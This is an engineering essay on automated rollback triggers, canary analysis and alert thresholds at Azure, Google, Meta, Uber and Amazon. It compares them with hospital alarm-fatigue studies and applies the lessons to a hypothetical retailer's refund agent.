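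Developers could also give each type of fault a weight from 0 to 100, with 1 as the default. A team might lower the weight of noisy timeouts to 0.01, or raise the weight of a programming error to 10 because it almost always meant a bug. In a test on control-plane releases from January to March 2019, ignoring the weights that developers had set for new faults reduced recall by 73.2% and precision by only 1.8%. Resetting only the raised weights, or only the lowered ones, had a similar effect. So lowering the weight of noisy faults may have helped Gandalf catch real ones, perhaps because the noise had been causing it to link faults to the wrong releases.

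A weight of zero removes a type of fault from the analysis altogether. Developers could reasonably set the weight of reboots to zero for operating system updates, since servers have to reboot when they receive a new image. But that setting would also hide a faulty image that made servers reboot repeatedly. Li and colleagues say developers rarely used zero except for special cases like these updates or when a signal "keeps causing false alarms", and the second use amounts to muting the signal. A very low weight carries some of the same risk, because a noisy signal is sometimes the only sign of a real problem, as it was for the control-plane fault that produced only generic timeouts.

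### Microsoft since 2020

Microsoft reported in a 2021 blog post, *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps*, that Azure had adopted Gandalf across all its servers and that it had become the standard check on every release for many services. The company again described engineers turning from sceptics into advocates but published no new error rates.

*AIOps Unleashed* (Xu, 2025), the slides from a talk by a Microsoft vice president, is less optimistic about trust. It warns that "confidence erodes quickly" and that engineers do not accept even a single false positive. It also lists human override and the need to explain everything among the difficulties of working with automated systems. By then, Azure was making more than 15,000 updates a day, and automatic health checks on releases had become part of a larger system called BRAIN. The slides credit BRAIN with reducing incident noise by 25% but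 don't define noise or mention missed faults.

An override contributed to an outage at Azure in October 2025. Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, has its own protection system for configuration changes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that on 7 October a software defect produced configuration data that some servers could not process, and the protection system blocked it. On 9 October, engineers bypassed the protection while manually cleaning up stuck data, and the bad data spread. Servers crashed, disrupting service mainly in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%).

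The engineers were doing maintenance, and their tools let them bypass the block, so they may not have doubted it. Microsoft has since removed the bypass, so that even cleanup work has to pass the same stages and health checks as any other change. This would have prevented the outage on 9 October, but engineers can no longer get past a false block quickly.

On 29 October, Azure Front Door failed again, this time without an override. Another bad configuration passed every health check because the servers crashed only during a later cleanup step. By then the configuration had spread worldwide and become the "last known good" version that an automatic rollback would restore. Microsoft changed the process so that such a fault now appears within ten seconds, and extended the rollout of new configurations from 5 to 10 minutes to about 45. An always-on trigger would still have missed the second fault,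 so Tiwari and colleagues were right to treat overrides and detection as separate problems.

### Google's canary analysis service

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that automatically evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Gandalf had to find the responsible release among many, whereas Google's service starts with one known change and compares the canary with a control group over the same period. It returns a pass or fail, and the tool managing the release decides whether to continue, roll back or call a person. The developers left out confidence scores because they didn't want each tool to have its own rule for interpreting them.

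One failed check fails the whole evaluation, so false alarms could accumulate quickly. To limit them, the service learns which checks usually fail when teams release a particular program, and ignores those failures. Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good measures worked much better than many weakly relevant ones. They warn that trying to make a canary test perfectly accurate can produce rigid rules that block acceptable releases.

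Google's engineers distrusted the service too. In some incidents, they disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version. The service's developers responded by adding explanations and graphs that engineers could follow without knowing statistics. Davidovič and Beyer don't report whether engineers then disregarded failed canaries less often.

Distrust could also make the service less accurate. If an engineer assumes that a correct failure is a false alarm and retries the release enough times, the service will learn to treat the harmful behavior as normal and stop reporting it. Gandalf's classifier had a similar weakness because it learned from teams' feedback, and a team that wrongly dismissed a no-go could have given it a false label.

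Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also say that groups without it had noticeably more outages that required a formal review, though those groups may have differed in other ways. The team considered ignoring a sample of failed evaluations, which could have shown how many were correct, but decided against it because outages vary too much in severity to give a clear measure of the service's value. The article gives no precision or recall, so the service's accuracy can't be compared with Gandalf's.

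### Automatic rollbacks at Meta and Uber

Meta has had the same trouble with its Service Health Checker, which evaluates every change to the company's code and configuration. A failed check usually causes a rollback. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that when most failures were false alarms, engineers stopped investigating them, and some asked to delete the checks. The false alarms came from thresholds that were too tight, groups of servers that were too small, and faults in other teams' services.

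Meta began estimating the precision and recall of every check. If engineers released the same change again after a rollback, that was one sign of a false alarm. Repeat releases can therefore help count some needless rollbacks, although an engineer who wrongly distrusts a check may also retry a harmful change. Meta's engineers can also run a revised check on 30 days of past data to see how many real faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. KL and colleagues found that most teams never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults did more good than helping individual teams. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours improved more checks than several quarters of work on dashboards.

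In one year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues don't define the rate, but two senior engineers confirmed it by reviewing 500 failures. Reviewing only failures can show what share of them were false, but not how often healthy releases fail the check. If Meta measured that share, precision rose from about 88% to about 97%. The paper gives no overall recall, even though it warns that a check too loose to fire catches nothing. It also doesn't report whether engineers investigated more failures afterwards, which would be the best evidence that they had regained trust.

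Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards that the company introduced for its machine-learning models in the first half of 2025. Uber rolls out each new model in stages and automatically restores the previous version if errors, response times or processor use exceed a threshold. For more than 75% of its critical online uses, it also runs the new model alongside the current one on the same live requests, without showing customers the new model's results. This "shadow testing" can reveal a change in predictions before it affects anyone.

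Uber gives each group of models a safety score based on how many have recent evaluations, shadow tests, unit tests and performance monitoring. The score measures whether safeguards exist, not whether they make correct decisions. The company does not report how many models it rolled back automatically or how many of those models were sound.

Uber plans to extend these methods to agents and to monitor more signals, such as whether an agent follows company policy and how often it invents information. Shadow testing will be harder with agents because they take actions. Engineers could not let a shadow copy of the retailer's agent pay a second refund, so they would have to simulate the refund tool, and the test would miss faults that occur only with the real tool.

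The new signals are also less certain than a server crash, so a simple pass-or-fail verdict is harder to defend. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) proposes a third verdict for applications built on language models, which is to hold a version that narrowly misses a quality target so that engineers can examine it. Only a severe failure, such as a score below 70% of the target, leads to immediate rejection. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* argues that teams should test how long the comparison runs and what margin triggers a rollback, instead of relying on custom.

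Agent teams can use Gandalf's spatial correlation without building as large a system. If the retailer must test a new prompt and a new payment tool at once, it can choose a separate random 5% of customers for each, instead of the same 5% as in the earlier example. If the new tool then causes refunds to fail, about 95% of the failed refunds will involve the old prompt. An engineer can check this evidence in a minute, and it would keep the trigger from reversing the wrong change.

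## Setting alert rules and matching the response to the evidence

Separate test groups let the retailer's engineers see which change to reverse. They still have to decide how many failed refunds should raise an alert, and whether the alert should wait until morning, wake someone or start a rollback. Google has published a detailed method for the first decision, and Amazon has described how it handles rollbacks. Neither company wrote for AI agents. Some agents handle few requests, and their failures range from a clumsy sentence to a payment to the wrong person.

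### Alerting on the error budget

Google starts from a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, which is equivalent to 43 minutes of total failure if requests arrive steadily.

The simplest rule raises an alert whenever at least 0.1% of requests have failed over the last ten minutes. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds and misses very little. But ten minutes at that failure rate uses only 0.02% of the month's budget. Engineers could receive an alert every ten minutes, or 144 a day, ignore every one and still meet the target.

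Measuring the failure rate over 36 hours, which is 5% of 30 days, removes most of these alerts. The rule then fires only when the service has used 5% of its budget, and it still detects a total outage in just over two minutes. But the measured rate stays high long after the fault has ended. After a total outage, the alert would stay on for about another 36 hours, and a second fault during that time would not raise a new alert.

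Many monitoring tools offer a simpler rule that fires only if the failure rate stays too high for a fixed time, such as an hour. With a one-hour timer, a total outage would use 140% of the month's budget before the alert fired. The timer also restarts whenever the service recovers, even briefly. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and the rule requires ten minutes of continuous failure. The alert never fires, although each outage uses almost 12% of the month's budget and all of it is gone in under an hour and a half.

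Google's solution uses the burn rate, which is the actual failure rate divided by the rate the target allows. With a 99.9% target, a failure rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1 and uses up the budget in exactly 30 days. A failure rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10 and uses it up in three days. A team first decides what share of the budget is worth a page, and over what period. The threshold is then

burn rate = share of budget × 30 days / period

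Google suggests paging when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. For a 30-day (720-hour) budget, these thresholds are burn rates of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4 and 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6. One threshold would not be enough, because a team that paged only at a burn rate of 36 would not be paged for a burn rate of 35, which uses up the budget in less than 21 hours.

Each rule also has a second window, one-twelfth as long as the first, and fires only if the failure rate is above the threshold in both. The long window shows that the fault has done significant damage, and the short one shows that it is still happening. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the one-hour rule fires after five or six minutes and stops within five minutes of recovery. Without the short window, it would keep firing for about an hour.

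| Response | Share of budget | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Failure rate with a 99.9% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Page** | 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% |
| **Page** | 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% |
| **Ticket** | 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% |
| **Ticket** | 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% |

The music service SoundCloud adopted all four rules. According to its *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, a total outage crosses the one-hour threshold after 52 seconds. SoundCloud also added short waiting times, from two minutes for the fastest rule to an hour for the tickets, although Google advises against them. When a service has just started to receive traffic, as a canary has at the start of every release, a few early errors dominate every window, however long.

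The retailer's muted alert counted every refund call that timed out, including those that succeeded on the second attempt. If it counted only refunds that failed for good, the nightly backups would use none of the budget. Under these rules, the later fault, in which 8% of refunds failed for good, would burn a 99.9% target's budget at a rate of 80 and page the engineer after about 11 minutes. With a 99% target, the burn rate would be only 8, and the page would come after four and a half hours. The target determines how soon the engineer is paged, so the retailer has to base it on how much harm failed refunds do.

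### An agent with ten requests an hour

A small company's agent may receive too few requests for its failure rate to be reliable. Google gives the example of a service with 10 requests an hour, or 7,200 in 30 days. A 99.9% target allows about seven failures in that time. A single failure uses 13.9% of that allowance and raises the hour's failure rate to 10%, which is enough to page the engineer.

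Google calls this a burn rate of 1,000, but its table gives that figure for a service in which every request fails. A 10% failure rate is 100 times the permitted 0.1%, so the burn rate is 100. This matches the budget figure, since one hour at a burn rate of 100 uses 100/720 of the budget, or 13.9%. The correction doesn't change the outcome, because both burn rates are far above 14.4.

Lowering the target to 99% would allow 72 failures a month, and the rule would page someone only after two failures among ten requests. But if 1% of requests fail independently, chance alone would still produce about six such pages a month. With a target below about 93%, the one-hour page can never fire. At 90%, for example, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10. A team that expects its agent to resolve nine conversations in ten without a handoff would therefore need different thresholds.

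One of several other remedies Google suggests is to add artificial traffic, such as a simulated customer who asks every few minutes for a refund on a test order. This works well for faults that affect everyone, such as a broken payment tool. But simulated customers make only a few of the kinds of requests that real ones make, and their successes can hide real failures. If 90 simulated requests succeed in an hour while all 10 real ones fail, the combined failure rate is only 10%, so the team should calculate the two rates separately.

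A team can also pool related services, such as agents that use the same payment tool. The pooled rate is steadier, but the complete failure of one small agent may barely change it. Google suggests adding a slower alert for each service to catch such failures.

The third remedy is to make each failure less harmful, by retrying the request or saving it to complete later. This may be the best option for agents, since it helps customers as well as engineers. It requires a tool that detects repeated requests, because otherwise a retried refund may be paid twice.

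None of these remedies accounts for how much more harm some agent failures do than others. For the retailer, 999 polite greetings don't make up for one refund paid to a stranger. Google points out that when each request is valuable and can't be repeated, a company may want to investigate every failure, because a budget alert would come too late. It also advises large teams to sort requests into a few classes and set one target for each class instead of tuning every alert separately, and the retailer could use three such classes.

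| Kind of failure | Example | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave or irreversible** | A refund goes to the wrong person | Page for every verified case |
| **Costly but recoverable** | A refund fails after all retries | Two-window rules with a strict target |
| **Minor** | The agent hands over a conversation it could have finished | Ticket if the rate stays high for days |

Gandalf's adjustable weights served a similar purpose for Azure's error types.

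The first row specifies "verified" because, at 10 conversations an hour, a judge model with a 5% false-positive rate would falsely page someone about 12 times a day. A program that compares the account paid with the account on the order would make far fewer mistakes. Judges' flags are also unsuitable for a strict error budget. If 5% of sound conversations count as failures, a healthy agent with a 99.9% success target burns its error budget at about 50 times the allowed rate all month.

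### What hospitals achieved by changing their alarms

Hospitals have tried similar changes and measured the results. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies of ways to reduce monitor alarms, each from a single hospital. Most of the hospitals changed several things at once, so their results can't show which change worked.

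| Change | Effect on alarms | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% (randomized trial)** | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for more than a minute in 6% of patients, compared with 2% |
| **Disposable electrode wires (randomized trial)** | 29% fewer alarms for a lost signal | No adverse outcomes |
| **New electrodes every day** | 46% fewer | Not reported |
| **Wider limits and new alarm priorities on a cardiac unit** | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
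| **Several changes on a children's ward** | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deterioration |

Only five of the eight studies measured safety. The oxygen trial gives the clearest warning because it changed one setting and assigned patients at random. The alarm at 90% had presumably prompted staff to help some patients before their oxygen fell further.

Another common remedy is a short delay before the alarm sounds, which removes many alarms because most are brief, as in the Kenyan newborn unit. Researchers used data from the same oxygen trial to estimate that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did. It would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

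*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes five rounds of changes at the Mayo Clinic for babies receiving extra oxygen. The unit widened the oxygen alarm limits from 90–95% to 86–97%, extended the delay from 10 to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. Low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour. The rate was 6 in later checks with the old sensor, so the new limits and delays probably account for most of the improvement.

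The babies spent 50% of their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the changes. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how far their oxygen fell during the other 50%. The project had no control group and did not track the babies' later health. The share of staff who said parents had expressed concern about how promptly staff responded to alarms fell from 51% to 32%. But the share who had seen alarm fatigue delay the response to an urgent situation fell only from 37% to 34%, a difference that could easily be chance.

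Software can also prompt nurses to change a patient's limits. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a program called Alarm Advisor in a 56-bed intensive care unit. When a nurse silenced an alarm, the program checked how often staff had silenced the same alarm in the past 30 minutes and how long the patient had been outside the limit during that time. If either figure was high, the program offered the nurse a chance to adjust the limit, but it never changed a setting by itself.

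The alarms that the program covered fell by 4.7%. Heart-rate, breathing-rate and blood-pressure alarms fell by 9% to 16%, but oxygen alarms did not fall significantly. The researchers reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarms in either period. The share of nurses reporting that an urgent alarm had recently gone unanswered fell from 44% to 25%, although only a third of the nurses completed the second survey. It is doubtful that the program caused these changes, because 70% of the nurses who responded had rarely or never seen its prompt. The second period was also in winter, when patients were sicker and may have moved less. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is Philips, which makes the program.

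More recent findings are mixed. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies published from 2021 to 2025. In one, setting heart-rate and breathing limits about 15% above and below suitable values for each patient reduced nonactionable alarms by up to 43%, but in another, individual limits increased the total number of alarms. The studies rarely assessed patients' outcomes. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency.

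Training has had modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of nurses' responses classified as effective rose from 39% to 47% after a four-hour workshop at an Iranian hospital. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues concluded from a pilot project in one Texas intensive care unit that new default settings and standard training were insufficient to improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*, 2016).

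### Responses short of a rollback

A team whose only response is a full rollback must either roll back or do nothing when the evidence is weak. *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists alternatives such as isolating some of the traffic, moving it elsewhere or using feature flags. AWS explains elsewhere that a feature flag turns one function on or off, so a team can disable a faulty feature without rolling back. A team can likewise turn off an agent's permission to use a tool.

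The retailer could arrange its responses as follows.

| Response | Evidence it requires | Harm it suits | Cost if the alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticket** | A weak or ambiguous signal | Builds up over days | A few minutes of working time |
| **Page** | Good evidence of present harm, whatever the cause | Builds up over hours | An interruption, perhaps at night |
| **Freeze the rollout** | Weak evidence against the new version | Any harm that the canary's small size can contain | A delayed improvement |
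| **Withdraw a permission or a segment** | Evidence of harm from one action or in one group, whatever the cause | Builds up within minutes | More handoffs to staff |
| **Full rollback** | Evidence that the new version is the cause | Serious, and spread across many functions | Lost improvements and possible conflicts with stored data |

Freezing a rollout means keeping the new version at its current share of traffic while somebody investigates. In the earlier example, leaving the new version live during an hour's investigation cost $2,800 on average. If only 5% of customers have it, the same hour costs about $140. Google gives a similar example of a service with a 99.999% reliability target. A total failure would use up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds, but if only 1% of users have the faulty version, the budget lasts 43 minutes, which is long enough for a person to act.

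Withdrawing a permission is often the best response to fast, expensive harm, such as Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012. If an agent handles 400 refunds a day and each handoff to staff costs $6, handing over all refunds costs $100 an hour. If a fault would lose $10,000 an hour, withdrawing the permission is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 1%, compared with 10% for the full rollback in the earlier example. It also works whether the fault is in the prompt, the payment tool or the bank, so the team doesn't have to identify the cause first.

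If the retailer removes the agent's refund tool, staff must have time to handle the extra refunds. The agent may also keep promising refunds that it can't pay, so the retailer should test it without the tool beforehand. Withdrawing the agent from one segment, such as a single language, requires more evidence than one bad day, since small segments often look bad by chance.

### When a person should confirm

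Asking a person to confirm a rollback makes sense while the expected cost of waiting is smaller than the expected saving from avoiding a needless rollback. With *p* as the probability of a real fault and *R* as the cost of a needless rollback, the longest worthwhile wait is

(1 − *p*) × *R* / (*p* × loss per hour)

For the retailer's $20,000 rollback and 28% precision, that comes to about five hours if the fault costs $10,000 an hour, and 51 minutes if it costs $60,000 an hour. These are upper limits, because they assume the investigation will give a clear answer. A team can use them to set a deadline, after which the trigger starts the rollback if nobody has decided.

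Having a person confirm a rollback is most useful when the evidence is a small drop in a judge's score, when the fault is confined to a canary, or when the new version has changed stored data in a way that the old one may misread. It is least useful when every minute of delay loses more money or private data, or when nobody is awake to respond. Flagsmith's *Automatic Rollback*, a blog post from a company that sells feature flags, recommends automating rollback only for failures that a team fully understands, can detect easily and can reverse. A crash at startup meets all three conditions, but a slight increase in an agent's rudeness probably meets only the condition of being reversible.

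### Amazon's automatic rollbacks

Amazon leaves most rollbacks to its software. Clare Liguori, an engineer at AWS, described the system in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments* (2020). Usually nobody watches a release. Each service has one high-severity alert, which fires if any of several measures is bad, including failure rates, latency, memory use and errors in the logs. The alert pages the engineer on duty and, if a release is in progress, starts rolling it back, often before the engineer responds.

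Amazon's rule is much less selective than Gandalf. If an alert fires for any of a team's services in a region, all the team's in-progress releases there roll back. When three releases are under way and one is faulty, two of the rollbacks are needless. AWS's *[DL.ADS.2] Implement automatic rollbacks for failed deployments* recommends protecting customers before anyone knows whether the new release is responsible.

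Under the earlier rule that a rollback is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *R* / (*R* + *L*), this is reasonable if *R* is small. Amazon automatically returns to an exact copy of software that was running shortly before. It has not published how many of its rollbacks were needless. Each needless rollback would do more harm at a retailer whose customers are in the middle of conversations, so that retailer has more reason to find out which change is at fault.

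Amazon also limits the damage a bad release can do. Each stage begins with "one box", where the release runs on a single server or handles a small share of requests, with at most 10% of the traffic. The one box has its own alerts because its failures might not show in the overall figures. For example, the retailer's faulty prompt caused 20% of refunds to fail in the canary, which received 5% of the traffic. With a 99% target, the canary's burn rate would be 20, enough for a page, while the burn rate for all traffic would be 1, enough for a ticket at most.

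The release then waits at least an hour after the one-box stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group. Reaching every region takes four or five business days. A stage can also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100, so that a quiet period doesn't count as success. The chance that 100 of an agent's conversations show no sign of a fault is less than 1% if the fault affects 5% of conversations, but 37% if it affects 1%. Brooker (2022) argues that even software that has passed every test will contain new flaws, because the real world produces situations that no testing program covers.

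Missing data needs its own rule. AppConfig, an Amazon service for releasing changes to settings, rolls back a change if an alert fires or if there is too little data to evaluate the alert, according to AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback*. On a busy website, missing data may mean that the new version has stopped working, but the same rule would needlessly roll back an agent every night that it had no customers at 3 a.m. Simulating customers or releasing only during busy hours would prevent this.

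Amazon avoids releases at night, on weekends and on holidays, and many of its teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons, so that someone is available if a rollback needs help. It freezes new releases while a high-severity alert is active, but developers can override the freeze to release a fix for a serious fault. The company's most senior engineers must review an urgent change before developers can shorten its waiting times.

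### Making the old version safe to return to

A trigger can roll back a change quickly only if the old version still works. Sandeep Pokkunuri of AWS reports in *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* that the most common obstacle to rolling back is a change in how programs store or exchange data. Even a tiny change can cause problems. If servers normally send each other a signal every five seconds and a new version sends it every ten, servers running the old version will treat the new ones as failed and disconnect them.

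Amazon splits such changes into two releases, much as Hilton recommends for databases. The first release can read both the old and new formats, and the second starts writing the new one. Engineers check that every server has the first release, then usually wait a few days before deploying the second. They can safely roll back the second release, but not both releases.

The same method would have prevented the retailer's problem with "refund approved", which meant different things to two versions of its agent. The first release would understand a new label, "refund paid", but not write it, and the second would start writing it. Because an agent reads notes as ordinary language, the engineers would have to test whether the first release interprets the label correctly in many conversations, as well as whether it can open the file.

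Amazon also rehearses rollbacks in a test environment. It installs the new version on about half of the servers, then on all of them, and then rolls it back in the same steps, while simulated requests continue. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database, whose developers deliberately roll back before every release because a rollback may not restore the state from before the upgrade. For an agent, the rehearsal should include conversations that the new version begins and the old version has to finish.

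### Measuring a trigger

Before a trigger controls live releases, a team can test it on past ones by feeding it the measurements from each release and comparing the results with what engineers later learned. Meta does this with 30 days of data. The method takes little effort, but the record contains only the faults that somebody found, and a release that the team rolled back has no later data to show whether it would have recovered. The team should also set some releases aside for testing when it adjusts the thresholds, because a rule tuned on ten old faults will do well on those ten even if it misses others.

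Hospital researchers face the same limitation. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates from past records that lowering an oxygen alarm threshold from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of low-oxygen alarms, and that a further 10-second delay might remove 42%. The paper describes these figures as hypothetical maximums because the data could not show which patients would have gone on to cross the new threshold.

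Running the trigger silently on current releases avoids some of these problems. The trigger records what it would have done but reverses nothing, so the old safeguards must remain active during the trial. Engineers judge each release without seeing what the trigger recorded. Sound releases stay live, so the team learns how they turn out.

A team can count false firings directly by comparing two identical versions. It gives the current version to two random groups of customers and treats one group as the canary. Because the versions are identical, any firing is false, and customers notice nothing. If a trigger never fires in 72 comparisons, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 370 comparisons, or a year at one a day. A retailer that divided all its traffic into ten pairs of groups could finish in 37 days.

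Each comparison of identical versions should last as long as a real canary and use the same checks, including repeated looks at the data, because even a sequential test guarantees its error rate only if the team has set it up correctly. These comparisons reveal false firings caused by noise, but not those caused by another team's faults, and they don't measure recall. To measure recall, engineers can plant known faults in a test environment, such as a prompt that leaves out order numbers, and count how many the trigger catches.

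Once the trigger is live, someone should record a verdict on every firing: the release was harmful, it was sound, something else was at fault, or nobody could tell. The last option means engineers don't have to guess. If 6 of 20 firings were right, 9 were wrong and 5 are uncertain, precision is between 30% and 55%. Even the lower figure is well above the 10% that the retailer's rollback rule required, so the trigger is still worth having.

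A team can't find missed faults by reviewing only the alerts that fired. To find them, it can investigate a random sample of the releases that passed, or check the alerts against a slower, independent measure. SoundCloud, for example, runs simulated visits to its site that detect small problems, but too slowly to be used for paging engineers. When these visits reveal a problem, engineers can check whether the faster alerts caught it.

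After a doubtful rollback, the most informative step is to release the rolled-back version again, unchanged, to a small group. The retailer could limit the risk by having staff approve each refund in that group. The length of the test depends on the original symptom. If the new version had been causing one refund in five to fail, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 1%, so the retailer could settle the question within a day. If a rise in handoffs from 10% to 11% had triggered the rollback, the retailer would need about 15,000 conversations with each version to detect that difference reliably. Accepting a small, uncertain loss may be cheaper than running that test.

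### Do quieter alerts miss more faults?

Reducing the number of alarms can remove true ones too, as the oxygen trial showed when lowering the oxygen limit removed both false and true alarms. Whether this happens depends on the method. Better electrodes remove alarms that never reflected the patient's condition, and the two studies that checked found no measurable harm. For the retailer, counting refunds that fail permanently is closer to using better electrodes, while raising the threshold from 2% to 5% is closer to lowering the oxygen limit.

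Compared with the ten-minute rule, Google's rules ignore any fault too small or too brief to use a meaningful share of the error budget, and they send slow faults to a ticket instead of a page. This loses nothing important if every failure does about the same harm. It would be a serious mistake for an agent whose rarest failure is also its worst, so such failures need an alert that doesn't depend on the budget.

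A common argument for quieter alerts, that engineers will respond better to the ones that remain, is plausible but not established by the evidence from hospitals. Nurses' reports improved with Alarm Advisor, but staff reports at the Mayo Clinic were mixed, and staff at the New York hospital described earlier responded more slowly as the number of alarms fell. A team therefore shouldn't accept a known loss of recall in the hope that greater attention will make up for it.

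Before changing an alert rule, engineers can check what they would lose by replaying the new version on every real fault they know of. They can write a narrow additional rule for any fault it would miss, then leave the old rule running silently for a month or two and review the alerts that only the old rule would have raised. If the retailer had done this when it raised its time-out threshold, it could have checked the log to see whether all the lost alerts came from the nightly backups.

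Reducing alerts can also make it practical to monitor more. One hospital in the review by Paine and colleagues monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, using wide limits and delays that kept alarms to about four per patient per day. Unlike most alarm studies, this one measured patient outcomes. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. The study did not assign patients at random, so other improvements may have contributed.
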